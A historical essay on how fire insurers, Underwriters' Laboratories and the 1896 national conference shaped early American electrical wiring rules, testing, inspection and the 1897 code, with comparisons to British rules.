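The most serious omission was the fuse. Extra conductivity protects a wire against a small overload, but it does almost nothing in a short circuit, when two wires touch and the current bypasses the lamps. In a 110-volt circuit that normally carries 5 amps, a short circuit with a total resistance of half an ohm raises the current to 220 amps. That is 44 times the normal current, and it produces more than 1,900 times the heat in the wire (44 × 44). A fuse would break the circuit, while the extra conductivity would cut the heat by only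 a third.

On a series arc loop a fuse would have been less useful, because the dynamos held the current roughly constant even when part of the loop short-circuited. Arc systems had probably caused most of the fires the board knew about. But the rules also covered incandescent lamps, and they let sellers decide whether to install fuses, the main protection for those lamps. Edison did use fuses. According to Harper Brothers' *Thomas Alva Edison* (1929), the plans for his New York network included boxes for "safety catches", as people then called them.

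Rules based on loss records tend to miss hazards in equipment that few people have bought yet, because insurers learn from the equipment that is already causing fires.

The rules did not cover dynamos, switches, the joints between wires or electric shock, and they set no limit on voltage. But the board had adopted them "subject to future additions", and other insurers soon added to them. By February 1882 a national association of underwriters had issued a fuller set, which the American Architect and Building News printed. In April the American Machinist's *Regulations for the Use of Electric Lighting apparatus* covered dynamos as well as wires and both kinds of lamp. Lynett (1950), in *NEC - History and Purpose*, records that the National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted the New York rules in 1882 and that Boston's insurers issued similar ones a month later.

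The *American Architect* said in February that very few of the published national precautions were in general use, because the lighting companies were "too intent upon present profit". It expected this to change because customers could now tell good work from bad and insurers could refuse to cover a building that broke the rules.

### Applications, wire samples and certificates

Anyone in New York who wanted electric light and fire insurance had to apply to the board's Committee on Police and Origin of Fires. Applicants had to give the number and kind of lamps, describe the proposed wiring, and state where the electricity would come from and whether the current would return through a second wire or through the ground. A ground return was more dangerous because a single bare spot touching a pipe could complete a circuit.

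The applicant also had to send a piece of the wire at least three feet long. "Some known electrician" had to estimate how much electricity the lamps needed and certify how much the wire could carry. This let the board check the conductivity rule without doing the calculation itself. But nothing in the rules stopped the electrician from working for the company selling the lights, and the sample could be better than the wire that went into the walls. The board therefore sent its own inspector to look at the finished work, and this inspection held up many of Edison's customers when Pearl Street opened.

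The paperwork also showed how many installations there were. In a December 1882 letter to the *New York Sun*, reprinted in the Harper Brothers biography, Edison's company said that it was lighting 193 buildings wired for 4,400 lamps. It said readers could verify the figures at the board's office, where the underwriters' inspector filed his certificates. Because insurers approved each installation, the board was collecting exposure figures, which nobody had for deaths from overhead wires.

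The board was stricter about endorsements. In May 1883, in *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to William A Anderson*, Edison asked whether he could print in his catalogue a statement that the underwriters knew of no fire caused by his system. Anderson, who had served on the committee behind the 1881 rules, replied the next day that the board did not endorse any particular patent. He wrote in *Letter from Mercantile Fire Insurance Co, William A Anderson* that he personally thought this policy should end, but that he would not act against the board's wishes. A certificate therefore meant only that one building's wiring had passed, not that the system was safe wherever it was installed.

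The penalty behind all this was the loss of insurance, and the board was willing to use it against Edison himself. In August 1883, after a fire at his premises, it recommended that every company cancel its policies on his property at Pearl and Goerck Streets. In the letter, Anderson's *Letter from New York Board of Fire Underwriters to Thomas Alva Edison*, the board complained about chimneys and piles of waste but did not mention wiring. It wanted metal waste boxes, emptied every day. Two days later Edison answered that he was making the changes at Goerck Street and would soon ask for an inspection.

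Besides reducing claims, the rules let insurers keep selling policies to customers who wanted electric light, while the applicant paid for the thicker wire and the electrician's certificate. Insurers also had a reason not to make the rules too strict. Earley quotes the minutes of the 1896 meeting that began the merger of the rival American codes, where someone warned that if high standards stopped people from building and wiring shops, "there will be no money to pay insurance premiums".

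### The British rules of 1882

Two bodies in Britain issued sets of rules in 1882, for different reasons. One was the Phoenix Fire Office, a London insurance company, whose engineer Musgrave Heaphy wrote its rules. Like the New York board, the Phoenix expected to pay for fire damage, and it could refuse to insure a building that did not comply.

The other set came from the committee of the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians, some of whose members made or sold the equipment. It is unclear whether insurers had asked the society to act, but the published rules mention no outside request. The engineers had their own motive, because each fire made electric light harder to sell. The society did not insure anyone, so its rules were only advice unless a customer, contractor or insurer insisted on them.

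The engineers did require a fuse in the main circuit, and others wherever a thick wire joined a thinner one, so that no part of the wiring could get hotter than 150°F (66°C). They called fuses "of the very essence of safety". They also forbade the use of gas or water pipes to complete a circuit and limited the voltage that people could come into contact with indoors. The New York rules included neither of these restrictions.

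The difference probably reflects who wrote the rules. New York's committee came from the insurance business and concentrated on how buildings had already caught fire. The London committee included physicists and engineers who could work out what a short circuit would do before one had caused a fire. This made them better than insurers at anticipating hazards, though insurers were better placed to enforce rules.

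Americans later cited Britain as a warning against strict rules. The speaker in 1896 claimed that the Board of Trade in London had made its rules so conservative that the whole business stagnated. That complaint was about a government department, not the Phoenix or the society. Safety rules were probably not the main cause of the stagnation. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let local authorities buy out a supply company on poor terms after 21 years, which discouraged investors until Parliament doubled the period in 1888.

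### Why the insurers learned so quickly

The insurers wrote rules within months of the first alarming fires, largely because fires were so frequent. At 0.7 fires a year per installation, the insurers of 65 mills could expect almost four a month. They could also quickly tell whether a rule worked. If the number of fires in six months fell from 23 to 12 after a new rule, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance. Electrocutions were much rarer. If New York's five deaths in 1888 had been followed by two the next year, the chance of seeing that few would have been about one in eight even if nothing had become safer.

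The fires were also easy to trace. The mills were close together, the mutuals' inspectors already visited them every quarter, and most of the fires were small enough to leave evidence, such as a charred beam with the wires still attached. A fire that destroys a mill usually destroys the evidence too.

Blame was harder to assign in New York, where interested parties tried to influence the verdict. In June 1883 an official of the underwriters suggested that Edison's men go to every fire in their district. Edison passed on the suggestion in *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to Charles Edward Chinnock* and told Chinnock to see that nobody blamed the company. Sending the men was useful because they could cut off the current, but it also meant that company employees might examine the wires before anyone else did.

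Gas companies, by contrast, may have tried to make electricity look more dangerous. In March 1883 Edison wrote that gas interests had distributed an anonymous pamphlet throughout New York listing fires caused by electric wires. His accusation is more specific than most made against the gas industry, but he was the industry's chief rival. An underwriter had less reason than either side to distort the count of electrical fires. If he blamed electricity for too many, he would drive away customers, and if he blamed it for too few, he would charge too little and lose money.

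That incentive applied only to losses the insurers paid for. A lineman's death cost a fire insurance company nothing, and insurers kept approving wire that gave linemen little protection. They could not have learned of the danger from their own records, which omitted electrocutions that did not start a fire.

The insurers also did not always start with the most expensive hazard. In February 1882 the *American Architect* pointed out that many houses fed air to their furnaces through wooden boxes. It claimed that refusing to insure such houses would save the companies more in three winter months than the electrical rules would in five years. The magazine found the insurers' inaction strange, but it gave no figures, so its comparison is only an opinion. The insurers may have acted on electricity first because few buildings had it yet, whereas a rule about furnaces would have angered thousands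 of existing customers.

The mill mutuals' rules seem to have worked. Atkinson wrote in 1900 that the rules had not changed materially since the early days of arc lighting. He thought his company probably insured more electrical equipment than almost any other in the world, and he said it had yet to pay for a considerable loss caused by electricity. He was praising his own company, and "considerable" does not rule out many small fires. The mills had also installed automatic sprinklers during the same twenty years, so the lack of large losses may be partly due to sprinklers putting out electrical fires before they spread.

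## Laboratory tests and the Underwriters' label

The insurers who wrote New York's 1881 wiring rules had no laboratory, so they learned which equipment was dangerous mainly from the fires they paid claims on. In 1894 an inspector, William Henry Merrill, began testing electrical goods for insurers in Chicago. His workshop grew into Underwriters' Laboratories, whose label still appears on American appliances.

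Most of what we know about the laboratory's early years comes from the laboratory itself. The fullest account of its methods is Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), to which the laboratory held the copyright. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016) is an authorised history, though it draws heavily on the work of an outside historian, Scott Knowles, who wrote *The Disaster Experts*. Both are better evidence of what the laboratory did than of how effective it was. The laboratory later went to court over its taxes, which provides an independent check on its finances.

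### The Chicago fair

The World's Columbian Exposition of 1893 filled a Chicago park with grand halls faced in plaster and jute, a plant fibre that burns easily. Miles of electric wire ran through the site. The Palace of Electricity worried fire insurers most, because its builders were connecting untried equipment close to the jute. In 1892 the insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. Daniel Burnham, who directed the construction, strengthened the fair's fire department and water supply and accepted stricter inspections than he had planned.

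The Chicago insurers also asked their colleagues in Boston for help, and Merrill came. He had studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when few people in the industry had any laboratory training, and he was working as an inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. He had urged the board to set up a laboratory to examine equipment before it went on sale, but the board had turned him down. In Chicago he followed the fire patrols around the site and checked the wiring, exhibits and fire alarms. The insurers then agreed to cover the fair, partly because of his inspections.

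It is hard to say how many fires he prevented. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the fair ran without a major electrical fire. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a company history, describes fires that kept breaking out and igniting the jute. Both accounts can be true if the fires stayed small, but Burnham's extra firemen and water may have helped keep them small.

The fair's deadliest fire broke out in the Cold Storage Building in the summer of 1893. Twelve firemen died, most of them when a badly designed smokestack collapsed. Wiring apparently had little to do with the fire, although the insurers had worried most about electricity, the newest technology on the site.

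### From a hayloft to a label

Manufacturers who met Merrill at the fair asked him how they could confirm that their products were safe. He proposed his laboratory again, and this time he found backers. UL Standards & Engagement's *About Us* names two regional insurers' associations, the Chicago Underwriters Association and the Western Insurance Union. Some electrical manufacturers also supported him. He started with about $350 of equipment on the third floor of a fire patrol station, in a room that was also the hayloft for the horses below.

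The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the stock insurers' association, soon began to contribute. In 1895 Merrill and his small staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

The regional laboratory then became a national one because of acetylene, a lighting gas made from water and calcium carbide. The first acetylene generators tended to explode. Insurers' engineers in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta all investigated them, and their reports began to conflict. A manufacturer who sold generators in all three regions could hardly satisfy three different verdicts, so the National Board concentrated the testing in Chicago. Everyone then got the same answer, but any mistake the laboratory made could spread across the country.

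In November 1901 Merrill incorporated the business as Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. Its Illinois charter allowed it to test appliances and to contract with manufacturers about recommending the appliances to insurers. Its first published standard, for tin-clad fire doors, appeared in 1903 (IAEI Magazine, *A Century of Safety Standards*). Publication let manufacturers read the requirements before building anything and check that rivals had to meet the same ones. In 1903 the National Board also gave money for a fireproof building on East Ohio Street in Chicago.

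The label service followed in 1906. Until then the laboratory had reported on samples, and now it certified the goods customers bought. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a May 1914 speech in which Merrill said manufacturers had used about 40 million labels the previous year and 30 million the year before.

### How a switch earned its label

In 1916, a manufacturer who wanted the label for a new light switch applied to the laboratory and described the switch. The laboratory told him how many samples to send and in what sizes. One sample was usually enough for a large machine, but for something as small as a switch the engineers often wanted many. They might also discuss the design with him beforehand and point out its weaknesses.

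Then the engineers tried to make it fail, a method one of them described to Brearley as "We give it hell." Brearley describes a test in which a batch of switches went through 6,000 operations, or about sixteen years of use for someone who turned a switch on and off once a day. Repetition matters because a small arc can form each time a switch breaks the circuit, and the arcs gradually damage the metal contacts, which raises their resistance and makes them run hotter. The engineers also tested unlikely but possible conditions because they expected customers to be careless.

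They wrote up the results to a fixed plan, which the laboratory set out in a 1911 manual. Each report described the device, listed the manufacturer's claims, recorded the tests and the device's performance in service, and ended with improvements and conclusions. This made it easier to compare two manufacturers' switches, or two tests of the same switch.

A council of outside experts had to accept the report before the laboratory approved the switch. Merrill said in 1914 that the council had 22 members, including the director of the federal Bureau of Standards, and that people with long experience of equipment in use were the best judges of test results. He overstated when he said the laboratory had "always" required the council's approval. UL Research Institutes' *UL Enterprise Taps Into Council Expertise to Pursue Safety Mission* dates the council's first meeting to 8 June 1911. Insurers'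 field engineers had reviewed the laboratory's opinions before then, and he may have been counting those reviews.

In 1916 the tests took from ten days to six months, averaging about a month, and about half of the products passed. With that many failures, the laboratory was clearly not just selling approvals, but the pass rate doesn't show how safe the successful products were. Some of the products that failed may have had only small faults, since many manufacturers could win approval by making a minor change and paying for another test. A comparison of fires caused by labelled and unlabelled switches would be much better evidence, but neither of the laboratory's histories includes one.

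Even after his switch was approved, the manufacturer had to wait for labels. An engineer visited the factory to make sure it could produce the switch in quantity. The laboratory then wrote a handbook listing every check for that product and gave copies to the local inspector and the manufacturer, so that the inspector could not invent requirements. The inspector examined the first batch against the handbook before handing over any labels. After that he came back regularly, sometimes without warning. The manufacturer could not change the design, even to improve it, without consulting the laboratory.

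Merrill insisted on these visits because he thought a test of a sample was "of itself, insufficient". Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose one switch in every hundred leaves the factory with a loose contact, and the laboratory tests ten:

Chance that all ten are sound: 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times = 0.90.

The test would miss the fault nine times out of ten, and more often if the manufacturer sent his best switches. By 1914 the laboratory did 60 percent of its work outside its own plant, and its inspectors covered about 1,000 factories. For some industries it also collected products after they had been in use and tested them again.

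Brearley tells of a manufacturer with labelled products from twelve factories who thought the visits were unnecessary because his own requirements were stricter than the laboratory's. The visiting inspectors found that some factories were ignoring his instructions and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. He needed three years to put everything right. The story comes from the laboratory and names nobody, but it is believable, because managers know what they have ordered but workers may do something different.

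### What tests could show and what they missed

A laboratory let engineers cause an accident on purpose, before a product had hurt anyone. In an early demonstration for Chicago insurers, Merrill's staff showed how quickly an incandescent bulb could set fire to a paper lampshade. An insurer who relied on claims would have had to wait for houses to burn, then work out from the debris that a lampshade had started the fire.

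Testing helped most with rare faults in new products. Suppose a badly designed switch causes one fire a year for every 10,000 in use. When 5,000 are in use, there will be about one fire every two years, probably spread among different insurers in different cities. The insurers could take a decade to notice a pattern, while an engineer who overloads the switch might find the weak contact in an afternoon.

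A fire at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago in 1903 showed what could happen without such tests. It killed 602 people in a building that had been advertised as fireproof. A stage light short-circuited and ignited a curtain. The staff's extinguishers were little more than tubes of baking soda, and the asbestos safety curtain didn't work properly. Later tests showed that the safety curtain contained highly flammable wood pulp, so it wouldn't have stopped the fire even if it had worked. Engineers could have found the faults in the extinguishers and the safety curtain before the theatre opened if somebody had asked them to check.

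A laboratory test could not show what would happen to a good product in a bad installation. Underwriters Laboratories describes the laboratory's later campaign against "home brew" wiring, in which householders used lamp cord to run extensions. Cord that was safe on a lamp could overheat if it supplied several appliances. Preventing this took wiring rules and inspectors, and Merrill also took part in the 1896 conference that set out to write a single national code.

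The engineers still needed loss records to know what to test for. The laboratory's newsletter, which began in 1915, printed reports of fires and accidents partly for their benefit. Merrill's preference for council members with field experience served the same purpose.

### Who paid

Insurers paid for the laboratory at first. The National Board put about $300,000 into it, according to *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (Arnold, 1942), a decision of the federal Board of Tax Appeals. But by 1912 manufacturers were already covering the running costs. In a speech that year, reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011), the National Board's president, George Babb, said that the board provided the buildings rent-free and that the laboratory charged each manufacturer roughly what his own tests cost.

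In 1917 the laboratory separated financially from the National Board and relied on manufacturers' fees, but the change was limited. The previous December, Merrill had complained about press notices claiming that the board made large annual contributions, because the laboratory's published accounts did not support this claim. The insurers also kept control of the laboratory. Arnold found that a few individuals held all its stock in trust for the National Board until a reorganisation in 1936. Afterwards, all but two of its fifteen trustees were officers of stock fire insurance companies.

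The laboratory's main protection against bias was that a manufacturer owed the testing fee whether his product passed or failed. This rule removed only part of the incentive to be lenient, because the laboratory also charged for labels and factory inspections, which only approved products needed. An approved switch could bring in money for as long as the factory made it. In 1937 manufacturers paid the laboratory $1.8 million, almost its entire income, and it made a profit of $183,000.

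The insurers' control was probably a stronger protection. Insurers would have to pay for many of the fires that lenient testing allowed, and they lost little if strict testing annoyed a manufacturer. The council also offered some protection, since its members were supposed to have no business interest in the products they reviewed.

Brearley also gives an example of the engineers' honesty. A manufacturer whose device had finally passed gave each of the four engineers a thousand-dollar watch. They handed the watches to the laboratory's president, who made the manufacturer take them back. The story is not entirely flattering, because the device had passed only after the manufacturer made changes that these engineers had suggested.

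The laboratory prided itself on not consulting for manufacturers whose products had failed. Yet Brearley says its engineers' early criticism had helped hundreds of products succeed. The advice probably made those products safer, but it also left engineers judging designs they had helped improve, which made the council's review more important.

### Secret failures and lawsuits

The laboratory published lists of the products it approved, but it reported a failure only to the manufacturer. A shopper couldn't tell whether an unlisted switch had failed or had never been tested, and couldn't pay for a test to find out. If about half of the products failed in 1916, the laboratory must have known of many faulty ones that shops were free to sell.

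This secrecy was practical because manufacturers would have submitted fewer products if a failure could ruin them. The label was meant to let buyers avoid bad products without anyone naming them. It worked at a Brooklyn auction in 1922, where dealers bid $10 per hundred for a box of electrical receptacles that the auctioneer called approved. When the buyer found that they were not on the laboratory's list, the auctioneer had to sell them again, and the best offer was $4. Brearley tells this story, and one auction proves little, but such a price difference would give manufacturers a good reason to seek approval.

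It would also make a refusal expensive, and some manufacturers fought back. The makers of rubber-covered wire argued with the laboratory over its requirements for five years before reaching an agreement. At its first meeting in 1911, the council resolved that only labelled rubber-covered wire was acceptable. That December a fire-hose manufacturer, the Gutta Percha and Rubber Manufacturing Company, sued the National Board, alleging that the board had damaged its business and was a monopoly in restraint of trade. The following April a judge struck out some of the allegations and let others stand.

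The hose company's complaint deserved a serious answer. Stock insurers set their rates jointly and also controlled the laboratory, so a manufacturer who thought a test unfair had few alternatives. But a manufacturer of bad hose would have made the same complaint. Someone with no stake in the result could have settled the technical question by retesting the hose.

These disputes help explain the 1917 separation. A few weeks before it, C. F. Shallcross of the National Board told Merrill that he wanted to keep the board out of "suits and controversies". He mentioned the wire dispute, the hose case and a lawsuit involving an acetylene company. The insurers seem to have wanted protection from lawsuits at least as much as more independent tests.

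The laboratory claimed a tax exemption as a charitable or scientific body and lost. In the appeal ruling, *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*, Minton (1943) called its work "science for the sake of business". The judges were deciding a tax question and did not find the tests unsound. Even Brearley wrote that insurers had founded the laboratory out of "pure self-interest". That motive could support accurate testing, because an insurer who misjudged a fire hazard would charge the wrong premium.

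The organisation still faced similar criticisms at the end of the century. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that manufacturers' testing fees made up more than 90 percent of the organisation's revenue and that it typically made safety decisions in private. The newspaper also reported that the organisation kept treating failures of one type of fire sprinkler as a problem with particular sites, even after millions were recalled for what a federal agency called a design defect.

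### Asbestos

The laboratory's first official report, which Merrill signed on 24 March 1894, covered an asbestos paper submitted by a manufacturer who claimed that it was fireproof and would not absorb moisture. Merrill agreed that it was fireproof, but he found that it absorbed moisture and that nobody should treat it as an electrical insulator. This was a useful result because damp wire coverings could start fires.

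Breathing in asbestos fibres can also scar the lungs and cause cancer. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work, along with that of the National Board and other fire experts, helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. It adds that the material saved many lives. Asbestos probably did save people from fires, but the company doesn't estimate how many, or how many people the dust killed, so we can't tell from its statement whether the benefit outweighed the harm.

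The fire tests were sound, but improving them would not have revealed the danger of asbestos. A fire test is over in hours, while diseases caused by asbestos usually take decades to appear. The laboratory also organised its reports around what a manufacturer claimed for his product, and a claim that it was fireproof gave an engineer no reason to ask about dust. To find the harm, someone had to follow the people who mined, made and installed asbestos, and compare their death rate with that of similar workers who did not handle it.

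Asbestos was an overlooked hazard. British factory inspectors reported the ill effects of its dust as early as 1898, while its use was still growing. But fire insurers paid nothing when a worker died of lung disease, just as they had paid nothing when a lineman died on wire that insurers had approved. The laboratory widened its work when other insurers asked. In 1914 an association concerned with workers' compensation arranged for it to inspect machines for danger to life, but inspectors would notice an unguarded blade much sooner than a hazard that caused disease slowly. Life insurers, however, had to pay for early deaths, and by 1918 American companies were generally refusing to cover asbestos workers.

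## One national code and the inspectors who enforced it

Laboratory tests could not prevent bad installation, so insurers also relied on wiring rules and inspectors. Both depended on the judgement of experienced people. They could warn of a bad practice before it caused many losses, but they might also generalise from the few cases they remembered, or favour their employers.

The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules are the best record of how such people reached decisions. The conference met in New York on 18 and 19 March 1896 to agree on one code for the whole country, and a stenographer recorded the arguments, including where people laughed.

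### From Cape May to New York

The National Electric Light Association, the lighting companies' trade body, had first tried six years earlier. In August 1890 its committee met delegates from fourteen insurance organisations and representatives of the Edison, Westinghouse and Thomson-Houston companies in Cape May, New Jersey. The meeting set up a joint bureau, whose subcommittee combined existing rules into a code that the association and several insurers' groups adopted.

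The bureau never met again because its president did not call a meeting, and the insurers went on changing the rules without the electrical companies. In 1893 C. M. Goddard of the New England Insurance Exchange brought insurers' inspectors together in the Underwriters' National Electric Association, which published its own national code that March, according to Lynett's history, *NEC*. The lighting companies disliked having no say. C. H. Wilmerding, president of their association, complained in 1896 that the companies often had to throw out large stocks of material that no longer met the rules.

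The booklet that the delegates used in 1896 printed three American sets of rules and two English ones, although histories of the code usually say that five American codes conflicted by 1895. The American sets came from the lighting association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters and the New England mill mutuals. Local conflicts may have been worse, since the chairman, William Hammer, said that five separate bureaus passed judgement on electrical work in New York City alone.

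The American codes disagreed on basic matters. For a copper wire almost half an inch thick, two of them allowed 175 amps and the National Board's allowed 218. Heat rises with the square of the current, so the National Board let the same wire produce 55 percent more heat (218² ÷ 175² ≈ 1.55).

The conference minutes name 22 people, although accounts often give the attendance as 23. The list has 23 entries because William Brophy, who represented two organisations, appears twice.

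### Who should have a vote

Alfred Stone, the architects' delegate, noticed that only some manufacturers had representatives in the room. He asked whether companies that made electrical goods should belong to the permanent organisation. S. Dana Greene of General Electric thought this a fair question and moved to refer it to a committee, which he then joined. The committee recommended that manufacturers attend and speak at future meetings but not vote on rules. Stone said the member who argued most strongly for this restriction came from an electrical company; this must have been Greene.

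Greene also proposed which organisations should draft the code, and he wrongly assured the meeting that none had a connection with the commercial production of apparatus or electricity. The lighting association represented companies that sold electricity, and many street railways generated their own. Insurers filled three of the seven seats on the drafting committee. Another went to Francis Crocker, a Columbia professor who represented the electrical engineers and had co-founded a company that made electric motors. When Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company praised Crocker as independent of the commercial interests "except incidentally", the stenographer recorded slight laughter.

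The manufacturers lost their vote but kept some influence, because they could still explain what their products could do and the conference planned to send them copies of the booklet for criticism. Charles Scott of Westinghouse objected to the general belief that manufacturers wanted to sell the poorest material they could. He argued that a high standard would help good manufacturers by removing cheap competition. That was probably true, but it also meant that established companies could gain from a rule stricter than safety required.

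City inspectors had no vote either, although they would have to enforce the rules. McDevitt, of the Philadelphia underwriters, and Morris Mead, of Pittsburgh's Bureau of Electricity, came only as advisers because they did not represent national organisations.

### Pipes, wires and remembered cases

The delegates had some measurements and insurance statistics, but they often argued from buildings they had seen. They argued this way about conduit, the pipe that protects wires inside walls. The insurers wanted it to have an insulating lining. Stone complained that this limited his clients to two or three patented products and made hidden wiring almost too expensive to use.

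Several delegates thought plain iron pipe was good enough. Harrison Smith, of the lighting association, pointed to the Dakota, a New York apartment building whose wires had run through unlined zinc tubes for about twelve years without trouble. William Merrill, who represented the National Board and ran its testing laboratory, replied that he knew of two high-voltage wires that had hung under the same metal staples for eight years. They had caused no trouble either, he said, but "it is not good construction."

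Merrill was right that one lucky building proves little. He also had better evidence in the insurers' statistics, which showed that current escaping to iron pipes and other metal caused more burn-outs than anything else. But he didn't say how many buildings had plain pipe and how many had lined, so nobody could tell which burned more often. Crocker thought only long experience would settle the matter.

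The 1897 code allowed plain iron or steel pipe if it was smooth inside and coated against rust. Wires in plain pipe needed an extra outer covering at least a thirty-second of an inch thick. These requirements addressed Merrill's worry that rough metal would cut the insulation, and owners no longer had to buy the patented linings.

The dispute over wire sizes had better data. Arthur Kennelly, by then an independent consultant, had measured how much wires heated up at different currents. He suggested that a wire was too hot if a person could not keep a bare hand on it, which happens at about 122°F (50°C). In a room at 86°F on a summer day, a wire can warm by 36°F before reaching that limit. The temperature rise is roughly proportional to the square of the current, so we can calculate how much extra current a wire could carry in an overload before reaching the limit. The table shows this margin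 for each set of rules.

| Rules | Temperature rise allowed at full load | Extra current before the rise reaches 36°F |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting association and mill mutuals | 18°F | 41% |
| National Board of Fire Underwriters | 25°F | 20% |
| British Board of Trade | 30°F | 10% |

Kennelly could calculate a wire size for any margin, but he said no one man was competent to choose the margin. Boston's Edison company wanted thick wires because its customers nearly always added lamps or fitted brighter ones. E. V. French of the mill mutuals described a test in which 240 amps softened a wire's waterproof insulation in about ten minutes. The National Board allowed that wire to carry 220 amps. Merrill then defended the National Board's higher limits, which allowed a safer layout with fewer fuses.

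The finished code kept the 220-amp limit, so only 9 percent more current would reproduce French's result. That margin was thin, though his test had damaged the insulation without starting a fire. French and Merrill largely agreed on the measurements but disagreed about how much safety was worth paying for.

### Should a code only forbid?

W. J. Jenks, who had belonged to the Cape May bureau, wanted the rules to be short. He thought a code should condemn bad practices without teaching electricians their trade, and he proposed commandments that each began "Thou shalt not". Scott disagreed because inspectors in small towns would also have to apply the rules and needed them to be full and explicit.

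Both kinds of rule could fail when inspectors followed them literally. James Ayer, of the lighting association, described inspectors in St. Louis who insisted on glass or porcelain tubes around wires in breweries, where the workmen kept breaking them. Brophy had a similar complaint about a rule he had written himself. It required the main switch to be where the wires entered the building, which for underground wires often meant a cellar that firemen could not reach. The 1897 version added that the switch must be in a "readily accessible place."

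Most of the rules say what "must" or "must not" be done, with reasons and advice in small print. Several also let inspectors grant exceptions in writing. The finished code was longer than Jenks wanted, and it gave inspectors some discretion.

Jones, the telegraph man, worried more about cost and blamed London's Board of Trade for holding back the business with conservative rules. The minutes give some reason to doubt him. Kennelly told the conference that the Board's new rules, issued only days earlier, let wires run hotter than any American code allowed. Jones may have been thinking of older rules. The new ones were stricter than the American codes about transformers, which could kill people, so neither country was stricter about every hazard.

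### Three rules from the 1897 code

According to later histories, about 1,200 people in the United States and Europe reviewed the committee's draft. The code appeared in 1897, and by the 1899 edition all nine associations in the conference had approved it. Three of its rules show what the delegates were trying to prevent.

McDevitt said that even the best fuses could carry 75 to 175 percent more current than their rating. C. J. H. Woodbury, who had moved from the mill insurers to the American Bell Telephone Company, had heard of a fuse marked 50 amps that carried 140 for over six months. Ratings also differed in meaning, because some manufacturers marked a fuse with the current it could carry safely and others with the current that would melt it.

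The National Board of Fire Underwriters' 1897 code required fuses to be stamped with about 80 percent of the highest current they could carry indefinitely. The stamped rating could not exceed the wire's limit. A wire rated at 12 amps could therefore have a fuse marked 12, which would melt somewhere above 15 amps. The wire would produce about 56 percent more heat at 15 amps than at 12, and more than thirteen times as much as at 12 if a fuse let through 44 amps.

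The code prohibited telegraph and telephone wires from sharing a cross-arm, the horizontal bar on a pole, with lighting or power wires. An overhead telephone line entering a building needed a device that would break the circuit if a dangerous current arrived. Linemen had died because a harmless wire touched a lighting wire, but the code's stated reason for the second rule was that such a wire could become "a source of fire hazard".

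**Power from streetcar lines.** A trolley line carried about 500 volts on one overhead wire and returned the current through the rails and the ground. Frank Ford of the American Street Railway Association wanted railways to be able to light more of their buildings from these lines, such as a new ferry house in New Jersey that was six miles from the nearest lighting company. Merrill objected that the current could leave the lamps and return through a gas pipe instead of its own wire. The fuse would not melt, because the total current would be normal, but an arc could burn through the pipe and ignite the gas.

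Ford thought good wiring and an automatic circuit breaker would make the arrangement safe. Merrill answered that nobody would maintain the breaker in a small mill as carefully as in a power station. He knew of a workman who had run a bare trolley wire to a motor indoors and told the occupant that covered wire would not work. The code banned the arrangement except in railway cars, car houses and power stations. This ruled out some installations that a good engineer could have made safe, because inspectors had no reliable way to keep the bad ones out.

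### Getting people to obey

At the 1896 conference, Merrill said that every clause in the existing rules was being "violated in a great many parts of the country every day." Insurers could refuse to cover a building, but that threat worked only if they knew about the wiring and the owner wanted insurance.

City and state governments could regulate other owners. Mead explained that Pittsburgh had created its inspection bureau by ordinance, under powers from the state legislature, and had adopted the insurers' rules. The city printed the rules, the laws and the inspection forms in one manual. It was stricter than the insurers in places, banning some thin wires that their table allowed. Mead wanted the new code to have legal force so that it would not be "a picture to be looked at".

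Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. Brophy, who worked for Boston's Wire Department, said that legitimate contractors gave him little trouble. His trouble came from unqualified men who charged less than good work would cost, didn't notify the insurers or the city, and tried to hide what they had done. Some charged customers to put back telephone wires that the city had ordered down, and an inspector then removed the wires again. Inspection records mostly covered people who were willing to let an inspector in, so the records probably made wiring look safer than it was.

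Owners could also make sound wiring dangerous after the inspector left. Jenks pointed out that someone who replaced 16-candlepower lamps with 32-candlepower ones doubled the current in the wires, and the insurers would not find out. Kennelly suggested fuse holders that accepted only the right size of fuse, so that an inspector could at least see when someone had changed one.

Inspectors also had trouble judging equipment on the spot. Jones asked how an inspector could get enough current in an unfinished building to test a 50-amp switch. Merrill preferred to publish lists of approved products, because an electrician in a small city like Racine, Wisconsin, could not measure a wire's insulation himself. Stone thought printing brand names amounted to a guarantee, and the conference voted to remove the names. The National Board of Fire Underwriters still printed a list of approved wires at the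 back of its 1897 edition. In 1899 it promised a separate list of approved fittings, to be revised every three months.

Boston shows what regular inspection could do. Lott (1901), the city's commissioner of wires, described its system in *Annual Report of the Wire Department for the Year 1900*. Each inspector walked his whole district every four or five weeks, so he quickly noticed changes. When the department began, most overhead lines lacked proper fuses or similar protection, but by 1900 inspectors seldom found a new line without it. They found abandoned wires almost daily and took them down. In one downtown block, the number of wires crossing the roofs had fallen from 954 in 1896 to ten or twelve.

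The outlying districts did less well. Lott admitted that he had too few inspectors and sometimes skipped general inspections there, and he expected that much of the wiring was unsatisfactory.

### Why protection from shock came later

The code of 1897 required some protection from shock, including sockets whose outer parts could not become live and insulated platforms around high-voltage machines that stood on the ground. But it focused more on fire, partly because fire insurers paid for burned buildings, while the family usually bore most of the loss when a shock killed someone.

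The argument over switchboards illustrates this difference. Power stations distributed current through thick copper bars, which most left bare. Brophy said that Boston could not allow bare high-voltage bars. The law made his department responsible for lives as well as property, he said, and the public would blame its head for a death. Merrill replied that 80 percent of the country's plants had bare bars and would be hard to change, and the national code allowed the bars to remain.

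Transformers were a harder problem. If a transformer's insulation failed, perhaps 2,000 volts from the street could enter household wires. If a loose strand of lamp cord then touched the metal socket, anyone who held the lamp while standing on a damp floor could die. Brophy knew of two recent deaths that followed insulation failures, one in Boston and one in nearby Winchester.

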